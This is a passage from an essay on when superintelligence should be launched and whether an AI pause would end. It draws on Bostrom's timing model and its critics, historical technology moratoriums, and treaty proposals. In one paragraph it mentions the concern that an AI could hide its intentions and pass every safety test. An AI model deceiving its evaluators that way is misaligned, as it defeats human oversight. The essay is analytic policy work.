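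In Bostrom's model, a permanent halt can also be rational for people who count only their own lives. Existing people do best if nobody ever launches superintelligence when they discount the future by 3 percent a year, launching carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety research makes no progress.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations, replacing people's preferences with their well-being and ignoring consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. In his view, nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic: making the bold claim that the world should hurry, then retreating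 under challenge to the modest claim that a particular moral view has certain implications.

Häggström points out that launching at once is sometimes optimal in the model even at a risk of 95 percent. In the basic model, that happens only if safety research is making no progress, so that the alternative is never to launch. But even in Bostrom's more moderate example with a 50 percent starting risk, the launch takes place when there is still almost a one-in-five chance that it will kill everyone.

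On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection under Bostrom's post. He argued that the model leaves out existing people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that concern for children favors a later launch, while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He also said that a patient can decide about surgery and still benefit from an analysis of its risks.

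Bostrom suggests that concern for parents and concern for children may roughly cancel out. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue. He had planned a separate analysis based on existential risk, but said when he posted the paper that it might never get done.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more strongly. He argued that counting only existing people determines the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on living citizens than on the distant future, so counting only existing people is closer to how societies make decisions than counting all possible lives. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. His reply is convincing because even modest concern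 for the future greatly changes the model's results.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion calculated how much longer existing people could wait if they gave up some of their expected life for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best time for existing people to launch is after 8 months, and they can then expect to live about 1,120 more years. If they gave up a tenth of that, they could wait 11 years. If they gave up half, they could wait at least 28 years in every case the participant tried.

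Critics objected particularly to the 97 percent figure. Bostrom replied that it is only the highest risk at which a launch would still raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and that he does not call such a risk acceptable. His general definition of the risk is the expected share of people a launch kills, so killing 97 percent of humanity for certain counts the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would reject the first outright, and someone who cares about future generations should think the second even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

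Other commenters said Bostrom had left out important possibilities. One pointed out that a failed launch could leave people in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than death. If failure were as bad as success is good, the break-even risk for launching today would fall from 97 percent to just under 49 percent. Others argued that people might live very long lives without superintelligence, through medical research or by preserving their bodies for later revival. Bostrom agreed that such advances would justify a longer wait, but said few people choose preservation and progress on aging has been slow. If people became safe individually and collectively, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favor a much slower pace.

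### Counting all future lives

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths during the wait hardly affect the result, because new generations replace the people who die. The danger in waiting is that some other catastrophe might end humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk.

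If safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate, this rule gives the same formula as Bostrom's with two changes. The background hazard rate δ takes the place of m0, and m1 drops out, so the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to

δ ÷ (δ + r)

With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and risk falling by 10 percent a year, this threshold is about 0.9 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is about 38 years, four times as long as Bostrom's 9.4. The results differ mainly because, on the person-affecting view, each year of waiting loses the 2.5 percent of people who die that year in the model, while on the impersonal view it adds a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything.

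This result also clarifies the ten-million-year figure in *Astronomical Waste*. It is the longest delay humanity should accept to reduce the risk by one percentage point, not a recommended wait. Once research has cut the risk to about 1 percent, waiting longer can gain little more, and other dangers make it a mistake.

If safety research cut the risk by only 2 percent a year, the threshold would be nearly 5 percent for humanity as a whole and 54 percent for existing people in Bostrom's model. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Because selfish actors should accept even higher risks, Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Such an actor might hold back at a 90 percent risk but launch if a technique lowered it to 50 percent.

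### If the pause may never end

Neither *Astronomical Waste* (2003) nor the timing formula in *Optimal Timing* includes the chance that a pause becomes permanent, though Bostrom lists that danger separately. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a delay of ten million years may be worth accepting for one percentage point of safety. With the chance of permanence included, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 is a net loss if it has more than about a 1.1 percent chance of leading to permanent stagnation, however long it was meant to last.

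The 2026 formula can also include lock-in, as a chance c, in each year of the pause, that the pause becomes permanent. If that happened, existing people would live out their normal lives without superintelligence.

1. A successful launch at time t gives people 1 ÷ m1 years of life on average, and never launching gives them 1 ÷ m0. If p is the risk at that time, the expected gain from launching is (1 − p) ÷ m1 − 1 ÷ m0.
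2. A person receives this gain only if they are still alive and the pause has not locked in. The chance of both falls at the rate m0 + c.
3. Waiting remains worthwhile until the gain from safety research, which is rp ÷ m1 per year, falls to the yearly loss, which is m0 + c times the expected gain.

Setting the two equal gives the best wait:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + c + r) ÷ ((m0 + c)(1 − m1/m0))]

If c is zero, this is Bostrom's formula. If c is 2 percent, the wait falls from 9.4 years to about 5.1, and the launch takes place at a risk of 29 percent instead of 19 percent.

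On the impersonal view, permanent stagnation is almost as great a loss as extinction, so c adds directly to the background hazard rate. The table shows both views for a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year and a background hazard of 0.1 percent. The values of c are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of lock-in | Best wait for existing people | Best wait counting all future lives |
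|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 8.0 years | 21 years |
| 1% | 6.9 years | 16 years |
| 2% | 5.1 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 2.0 years | 4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2 months |

The possibility of lock-in matters most to people who care about the distant future. If lock-in is impossible, they should wait until the risk is below 1 percent, but if it has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, they should launch once the risk falls to 17 percent. This is the strongest form of the stagnation argument, because it uses the values of the people most inclined to wait. Even this argument supports a pause of about ten years in this example.

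Which halts count as lock-in also depends on the moral view. For people alive today, a halt of 150 years is as bad as a permanent one, because they would not live to see it end. On the impersonal view, which counts all future lives, a halt of 300 years would lose about a quarter of the future's expected value if the background hazard were 0.1 percent a year, and much less if it were lower. The chance of lock-in is therefore smaller on the impersonal view than for existing people, perhaps much smaller if most long halts eventually end.

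A constant yearly chance is also a simplification. The chance differs between kinds of pause, and it might grow over time as laboratories close and enforcement agencies become established. If it grows, short pauses would be safer than the table suggests and long ones more dangerous.

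## Historical cases of restrained or lost technology

How long a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that it becomes permanent, and the best evidence about that chance comes from earlier restraints on technology. Scientists and governments have held back technologies for periods ranging from months to generations. Four modern cases come from biology, aviation and energy. Two older cases come from Japan and Tasmania, and historians and archaeologists dispute the facts of both.

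### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from two different sources. In 1973 the biologist John Morrow and several colleagues put frog genes into bacteria, and the bacteria copied them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts that the experiment encouraged entrepreneurs but raised fears that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross between species and escape from the laboratory.

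On July 26, 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiments until they understood the hazards better or had found ways to contain them. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

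In February 1975, 150 scientists from several countries met for four days at Asilomar, a conference center in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. A main purpose was to decide whether to lift the moratorium and on what terms. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict guidelines. The moratorium had lasted seven months. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the conference with the safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976.

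Those guidelines matched precautions to risk, so scientists could do riskier experiments only in sealed laboratories or with bacteria too weak to survive outside them. As the work went on without accidents, the NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. By then a new company, Genentech, was using bacteria to make human insulin, which US regulators approved for sale in 1982.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month halt on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, then extended it while a panel of residents studied the risks. The council let the work resume in early 1977 under a city ordinance. People who fear endless pauses would have predicted the extension, but the panel had a specific question to answer, and the halt ended once the panel had answered it.

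The people who asked for the 1974 moratorium wanted to do the research themselves, so they had a strong reason to end it. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique while the moratorium was in force. The case is therefore a good model for a pause that working scientists impose on themselves, but not for a ban that outsiders impose on an industry they distrust.

### Supersonic flight over land, from 1973

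In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission, because people on the ground hear the resulting shock waves as a loud boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to repeal the ban, nobody could reliably monitor or control sonic booms at the time, and researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept. The FAA therefore banned the speed itself, but it said even then that its target was the boom and that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might one day be possible.

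The reason for the ban could thus cease to apply, but the FAA set no expiry date, review schedule or noise level at which flights would be allowed. It began work on noise standards for future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed some in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research. In 2018 Congress told the agency to take the lead on supersonic rules. In 2021 the FAA simplified the application for special permits, but these covered only research and testing, so airlines could not use them to carry passengers.

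An executive order of June 6, 2025, directed the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, and the agency published its proposal in 2026. The proposal would let aircraft exceed the speed of sound as long as the pressure of the boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The boom from Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, was about 2 pounds per square foot. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that public comments closed on August 17, 2026, with the ban still in the regulations. The order requires final noise standards by June 2027. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, expected the sponsors of a related bill to push to pass it before the current Congress ends (*FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*).

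The ban on overland supersonic flight was originally described as a response to the limits of 1970s technology, but it has lasted 53 years. This is partly because it discouraged people from producing the evidence that would have ended it. In 1978 the FAA said it lacked the technical information to set standards for future supersonic aircraft, and in 1994 it again wanted more research. Manufacturers had little reason to design a quiet supersonic airliner that no airline could fly between New York and Los Angeles. The recombinant DNA guidelines had the opposite effect, because regulators learned something about the danger from each contained experiment.

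The harm done by the ban is also hard to measure. The FAA could quantify only about $2.4 million in savings, nearly all of it from paperwork for flight permits, and nobody can count the aircraft that companies never designed. The ban can't be the only reason for their absence, since Concorde could fly supersonically over the ocean and still attracted only two airlines. Supersonic passenger travel ended worldwide when they retired it in 2003.

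### Nuclear power in the United States since the 1970s

Hanson has written that societies worried about big changes have "typically just blocked change indefinitely." When a commenter on his post asked for an example, another named nuclear energy as the classic one. The first commenter objected that many countries, including the United States, run dozens of reactors. The reply was that nuclear energy's potential had been far larger.

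American utilities canceled every nuclear reactor they had ordered after 1973, and they ordered none between 1978 and the late 2000s. But they kept their existing plants running and finished many that they had already begun. Output from American reactors roughly tripled between 1980 and 2000, and nuclear power still supplies almost a fifth of the country's electricity.

No single authority imposed the halt in US nuclear construction, and there was no formal national ban to repeal. Orders for new plants had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, because growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. After the accident, the federal regulator demanded costly changes to plants under construction, and many of those plants took more than a decade to finish. There is evidence for both regulatory and economic explanations of the halt.

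Some states did pass formal bans. A 1976 California law forbids new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a proven way to permanently dispose of the most radioactive waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it. Fifty years after the law passed, the government still has not met that condition. Several other states, including Wisconsin and Kentucky, have repealed similar laws.

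The United States' capacity to build nuclear reactors decayed over a thirty-year gap, but it did not disappear. In 2012 the federal regulator licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Suppliers and construction crews had to relearn work that their predecessors had done routinely in the 1960s. China finished reactors of this American design in 2018, before either Vogtle reactor opened.

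Demand for electricity is now encouraging a return to nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centers from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor closed in 2019, and its owner plans to reopen it.

### Human reproductive cloning since 1997

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning a human being and asked private researchers to hold off as well. That June, a presidential commission recommended that Congress ban the practice with a law that would expire after three to five years unless renewed. Congress never passed such a law. The Council of Europe adopted a binding ban in 1998, and dozens of countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against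 all human cloning in 2005.

Human reproductive cloning is the closest modern example of a technology halted worldwide for good so far. Nobody has shown that a cloned person has ever been born, although a company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002. Any scientist who tried would risk prosecution for a procedure that would probably harm the child, since Dolly the sheep was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts and many cloned animals die early or are born with defects. Few people want human cloning badly enough to press for change, because infertile couples have other treatments.

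In 1997 California's legislature banned reproductive cloning for five years, and in 2002, after an advisory committee had studied the question, it made the ban permanent. The expiry date forced lawmakers to reconsider the ban but did not guarantee that it would end. American rules on embryo research come even closer to the endless postponement that Bostrom describes. In 1996 Congress used a one-year spending law to bar federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since.

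The halt covers one use of the technology, and knowledge of the underlying technique has kept growing. Scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a team in Shanghai announced in 2018 the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly the sheep.

A permanent restraint may also be a good one. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that history makes technological change look better than it is. Changes that go ahead despite opposition usually turn out well, but when opponents are right they tend to win, and nobody sees the harm they prevented. Reproductive cloning may be an example. The argument does not show that opponents who win are usually right, but it does mean that a restraint is not a mistake just because it has lasted a long time.

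### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous story of a society giving up a technology comes from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637 and went back to the sword. Tamara Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, describes the work of Japanese historians who have rejected the story since the 1980s. Enomoto suggests that Perrin's story appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

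In 1588 Hideyoshi Toyotomi, the warlord who unified Japan, ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, but his officials mainly sought swords, because carrying one marked a man as a warrior. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867, villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In one survey of the Kumamoto domain, the number of villagers' guns rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, a period when, by Perrin's account, guns were vanishing. In another region, 955 mountain households owned 436 guns in 1745. Records from the Matsumoto domain in 1687 list more than 1,000 guns among the peasants and only 200 among the warriors.

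People gave up shooting at each other. The shogunate threatened to destroy whole villages if they used guns in disputes over land or water. Lords and peasants also came to an informal understanding not to fire on each other, and during protests villagers used guns only to give signals. Japan's strict modern gun laws come instead from the Allied occupation after 1945.

Japanese gunmaking declined under the Tokugawa shogunate, although the Japanese did not give up their guns as Perrin claimed. The shogunate restricted the manufacture of guns from 1607. In Sakai, a leading gunmaking town, production fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 a year or fewer around 1700. The Japanese knew of the more reliable flintlock from 1643, yet went on making matchlocks, which are fired with a smoldering cord. Two centuries of peace had removed the main reason to improve weapons, and a government that controlled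 production had reasons to discourage improvement.

That standstill ended after American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, and Japan's rulers and regional lords rushed to buy modern rifles and artillery. The shogunate fell in 1868. This is the only deliberate restraint considered here that lasted longer than a century, which is about how long a pause in AI would have to last before falling population did serious damage. It lasted only as long as the government could keep foreign rivals out.

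### Lost tools in Tasmania

Tasmania matters to the stagnation argument because its people, who never decided to restrain technology, may have lost skills simply by being few and isolated. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposes how this could happen.

People probably walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal groups across the strait had hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. Some of the gap seems to have come from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the island's archaeological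 record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time, though one archaeologist has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished.

Henrich explains the losses with a model of learning. In each generation, N people try to copy whoever is best at a skill, such as making nets. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few get lucky or find an improvement, and the next generation copies them. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

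Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β measures how widely the copies vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one of them will match or beat the original. Setting Δz to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

If α is five times β, as it might be for an easy skill, about 83 people are enough to maintain it. If α is eight times β, as it might be for a hard skill, it takes about 1,700. Suppose a flood halves a population of 2,000. The easy skill keeps improving while the hard one gets worse each generation, until it is simple enough for a thousand learners to maintain. This matches Henrich's account of Tasmania, where some stone tools improved slightly while more complicated equipment disappeared.

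#### The dispute over the model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the evidence and the model behind the claim that Tasmanians lost technology because their pool of learners shrank. They argue that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which all required more skill. If a shrinking pool of learners had been the cause, the harder crafts should have disappeared first.

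They also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that in simulations where everyone does so, population size has no effect on skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already covered this. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the threshold N* stays the same. The effect of population size vanishes only if p is exactly zero, and studies of foragers show that people learn from great hunters as well as from their fathers. This reply succeeds, and it agrees with earlier work by one of the critics. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, reported that Henrich's model largely held up under more cautious assumptions.

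The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against other explanations, such as harsh environments. Larger populations had more complex tools in only two of them. Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies counted the people in each group, while the model is about everyone who shares information, including trading partners and neighbors. Experiments also disagree, though some have found that larger groups build up skills better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people designed paper planes after seeing their predecessors' work. The planes improved over the generations when people saw one predecessor's work, but not when they saw the work of several, perhaps because that was too much to take in.

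Henrich and colleagues say that little in their theory depends on Tasmania, and they leave the case for separate treatment. But Tasmania matters a great deal to the stagnation argument, as the usual example of isolation making people forget what they knew. On the present evidence, Tasmanians certainly lost one simple craft and may have lost several others. They also numbered a few thousand and had no writing. Books and recordings make skills easier to copy, which lowers α, and even the shrinking populations in demographers' forecasts would number in the hundreds of millions for centuries.

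Henrich's model may apply better to small groups of specialists inside a large society. Very few people know how to build a nuclear reactor or a machine that prints the most advanced chips, and much of their knowledge comes from practical experience and isn't written down. The trouble at the Vogtle nuclear plant resembles this process more closely than anything that would happen to society as a whole.

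### Which restraints ended

| Case | Stated end condition | Who could lift it | Commercial demand | Rivals abroad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Hazards understood or contained | The scientists themselves | Strong | None broke the moratorium | Ended after 7 months |
| Supersonic flight over US land, from 1973 | None | FAA | Weak for decades | Concorde, until 2003 | In force after 53 years; repeal proposed |
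| New US nuclear plants, from the 1970s | None nationally; waste disposal in California | No single body | Weak until recently | Many, including France and China | Building resumed after about 30 years, at high cost |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Five-year limit in California, later removed | Each country's legislature | Very weak | None | Still holds |
| Gun development in Japan, 1607 to 1850s | None | The shogunate | Mostly farmers and hunters | Kept out until 1853 | Ended under foreign pressure |
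| Tools in Tasmania, after about 10,000 years ago | Nobody imposed it | Nobody | Does not apply | No contact | Ended when Europeans arrived |

A condition for ending a pause helps only if the people who want to resume can meet it. Biologists who paused recombinant DNA research could study its hazards and breed weaker bacteria. California's condition for new nuclear plants depended on a national waste site, which utilities could not open, so the decision was left with politicians in Washington and Nevada.

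Giving a body the power to lift a restraint doesn't ensure that it will. The FAA could have replaced its ban on civil supersonic flight over land at any time, but didn't until a president ordered it to. Regulators tend to be blamed for noise or accidents and get little credit for inventions, so an agency left to itself has a reason to wait. By contrast, the scientists making the decisions at Asilomar were the ones whose research was being delayed.

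Commercial demand best distinguishes the restraints that ended from those that lasted. Demand was strong for recombinant DNA, where restraint ended quickly, and weak for cloning, where restraint has held. Companies also showed interest before the moves to legalize supersonic flight and return to nuclear power. But demand depends partly on the restraint itself, because a technology that nobody may develop stays expensive and attracts few customers. By this test, a pause in AI would face heavy pressure to end, because demand for AI already exists.

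Foreign rivals ended Japan's restraint by force. In nuclear power, they kept the necessary skills alive. Neither effect is quick. France kept building reactors for two decades after American orders stopped, and this did not lead the United States to resume.

### Regional restraint and global restraint

These cases provide little evidence about a global halt, the case where the stagnation argument most needs it. Most of the restraints covered one country, while others kept using the technology. Those other countries showed the restrained country what it was missing and preserved the knowledge it needed when it reversed its policy. A global halt would have neither the example nor the preserved knowledge. Another participant in the discussion of Hanson's post objected that during a worldwide pause, no outside adopter would show what was being lost by waiting.

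The objection weakens Hanson's use of history, because the harm visible in regional cases is harm relative to a neighbor that went ahead. But it also supports Bostrom's view that a global ban is the kind most likely to become permanent. A worldwide restraint may still break down early, because every capable country must agree to it and keep agreeing. Of the two restraints with nearly worldwide reach, the moratorium on recombinant DNA ended in seven months, and the halt on cloning people has lasted nearly thirty years. Both covered a narrow set of activities.

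The four modern restraints have lasted about 117 years in total, if the nuclear one ran from 1978 to 2012. Two of them have ended, which gives a crude rate of about 1.7 percent a year. The rate is half that if the nuclear restraint is counted as ongoing on the grounds that American utilities still build so few reactors. Neither rate shows whether a restraint that has lasted fifty years will last five hundred.

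Selection bias is a further problem. People remember restraints that lasted long enough to become controversial or that ended in a famous meeting. Short delays that officials quietly dropped leave little trace, and so do inventions that a ban prevented so completely that nobody knows they were possible. Missing the short delays makes restraints look more durable than they are, and missing the prevented inventions makes them look less harmful.

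None of these restraints stopped technological progress as a whole, either. While the supersonic ban stood, computers improved and engineers learned to model shock waves and to fly so that the boom never reaches the ground. The FAA now cites such advances as its reason for repeal. Nuclear engineers likewise had materials and software in 2012 that their predecessors lacked. Progress elsewhere made these technologies easier to resume, even as the skills specific to them decayed. A slowdown broad enough to hold back research in general would remove much of that help, and there is no modern example of one.

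## AI pauses: would they end?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose an indefinite pause on advanced AI, meaning a halt with no fixed end date. He was referring to legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world without such restrictions. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. His figure is not an estimate of permanent stagnation, because it would include a ban that ended after fifteen years.

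Barnett described three routes to such a pause:

1. Governments write an open-ended ban into law, because people come to fear AI as they fear human cloning.
2. Governments impose a temporary halt and then extend it.
3. Governments allow AI development in principle but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone can do it, which he thought was roughly the situation of nuclear power in the United States.

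His example of an extended halt is Germany. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the German government suspended its plans to run its reactors for longer and shut the oldest ones for three months. Before the three months were up, it had decided to close every reactor, and the last went offline in April 2023. So a temporary halt can become a lasting one very quickly. But Germany was unusually ready for the change, because many voters already wanted a phase-out, an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and the plans to extend the reactors' lives were only months old.

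Barnett expected governments to extend a pause in AI by default, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. Many safety researchers worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, and such a system could pass any test. If companies had to prove safety before releasing anything, he doubted that they could do it in six months, and thought it might take decades or even centuries. Restarting would also look more dangerous the longer the pause went on, because chips would keep getting cheaper and developers who were suddenly free to use them could produce a leap in capability almost overnight. Officials who expected this might prefer to keep the pause. The people who had asked for the pause would not control it. Workers afraid for their jobs, or people who liked the world as it was, could support it for reasons that safety research would not address.

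Barnett also sorted past moratoriums into those that ended soon and those that became bans. He puts the halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 in the second group, linking it to the 1963 treaty against testing above ground. But the halt collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. This history suggests that a halt among rivals is fragile, and that they may replace it with a rule that lets the work continue in another form.

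He did not find a permanent halt particularly plausible himself. He argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need something like a world government, because any country that ignored it could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where countries gain far less by refusing to cooperate. Enforcement would also become harder every year, because the price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, even a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade. He worried less about permanence than about the surveillance that a long halt would require and the prosperity it would delay.

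If the chance of an indefinite pause were 30 percent, and one in twenty such pauses never ended, the chance of a permanent halt would be 1.5 percent. On the impersonal view, that risk is enough to cancel a safety gain of one percentage point. A halt of more than ten years would presumably improve safety by more than one percentage point.

One critic of Barnett's argument replied that states would give up a pause before they accepted the totalitarian controls needed to maintain it. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. Another critic wanted a moratorium that led to permanent restrictions on dangerous systems, with each kind of AI allowed once experts had found it safe. The critic compared this to banning nuclear explosions while permitting power plants. Such restrictions could last forever without causing stagnation, as long as the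 permitted part of the technology kept growing.

### How postponement repeats itself

A pause could also last because the people in charge keep postponing its end, as Bostrom fears. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 percent a minute, and people do not treat the rest of their lives that way. They give special weight to whatever is about to happen, which economists call hyperbolic discounting.

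This could delay an AI launch. Suppose officials give everything after the present year half weight. Launching brings an immediate harm of 8, in danger and public fear, and a benefit of 12 in a later year. A launch this year is worth −8 + 6 = −2, so they decline. A launch next year is worth half of −8 + 12, or +2, so they schedule one. When next year arrives, they face the same numbers and postpone again, though they sincerely intend to launch each time. They could avoid this by adopting a rule a year ahead that was hard to undo, which is a reason to set the terms for ending a pause before it begins.

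Bostrom's other mechanism, in which each new generation of decision-makers has its own reasons to wait, requires no such inconsistency. In his timing model, though, the delay eventually ends if safety research keeps reducing the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people with 60 years left to live should launch once it reaches about 13 percent, and their successors would use the same threshold. Delay could be endless if each group expects progress that never comes. A group that faces a 50 percent risk and expects it to fall by 10 percent a year would wait about 13 years. If the risk were still 50 percent at the end, the next group could expect the same decline and wait again.

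Bostrom also lists effects that make a pause less likely to be permanent. A pause that comes too early may strike people as pointless and make them less willing to try another. If a pause covers only the training of AI systems while chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to build dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware. The pause would then be impossible to enforce and would end in the most dangerous way.

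### Three kinds of pause

The danger of a pause depends on who is pausing. Bostrom compares three cases: a leading developer using up its lead, a government imposing a moratorium, and an international agreement banning the work.

A leading developer that pauses might persuade a rival that catches up to pause too, perhaps with government help, but other companies would eventually reach the same level. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement agency and ends without anyone having to lift it. Its drawback is that it would be short, since he estimates that the current leader, whoever that is, is a few months ahead.

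A national moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks how long depends partly on its origin. If officials impose it for technical reasons, they are more likely to lift it when those reasons no longer apply. If it comes out of a broad political movement against AI, the idea of superintelligence may become stigmatized, making the ban politically harder to lift. He thinks a rule that permits development once it meets safety standards is better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. A moratorium that exempts national security might move AI work into the military without stopping it, which would be dangerous for other reasons but would not be stagnation.

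A tightly enforced international ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, but Bostrom also describes a smaller agreement that avoids much of this danger. If the United States and China were nearly tied in AI development, both could suspend their large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centers were idle. This would give them time for safety work without creating a permanent authority over AI.

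### What pause advocates want in the end

Many people who call for a halt do not want it to be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the strictest ban, are the hardest test of this claim. Their model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have unlimited duration and create an international agency to track AI chips, limit training runs and restrict research.

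Yudkowsky and Soares defend their proposed treaty's lack of an end date as normal practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no expiry date either, and countries sometimes replace treaties of unlimited duration, as they did in 1994 when they replaced the 1947 trade agreement known as GATT with a new one. Under the proposed treaty, countries would also hold a review conference every three years.

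Ending the ban would nevertheless be very difficult under the draft treaty. A majority of the agency's fifteen-member council could change the numerical limits on training runs and chip clusters, but repealing the ban would take an amendment, which any one country could block. If the treaty had 100 members and each independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is about 37 percent. A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, other members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities.

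The draft treaty's definition of superintelligence makes the ban harder to end. It covers any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Even an entirely benevolent superintelligence would have that capability, so the treaty would forbid it until every member agreed to change the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares chose not to include a plan for resuming AI development because they thought that agreeing on one would be an extra, difficult step, and that countries could negotiate it separately.

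*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same website, argues that aligning AI with human values looks solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. It suggests using biotechnology to make some people more intelligent than Einstein and giving them years or decades to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. It presents this as the most promising of many options, though one that may not work. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could steer it.

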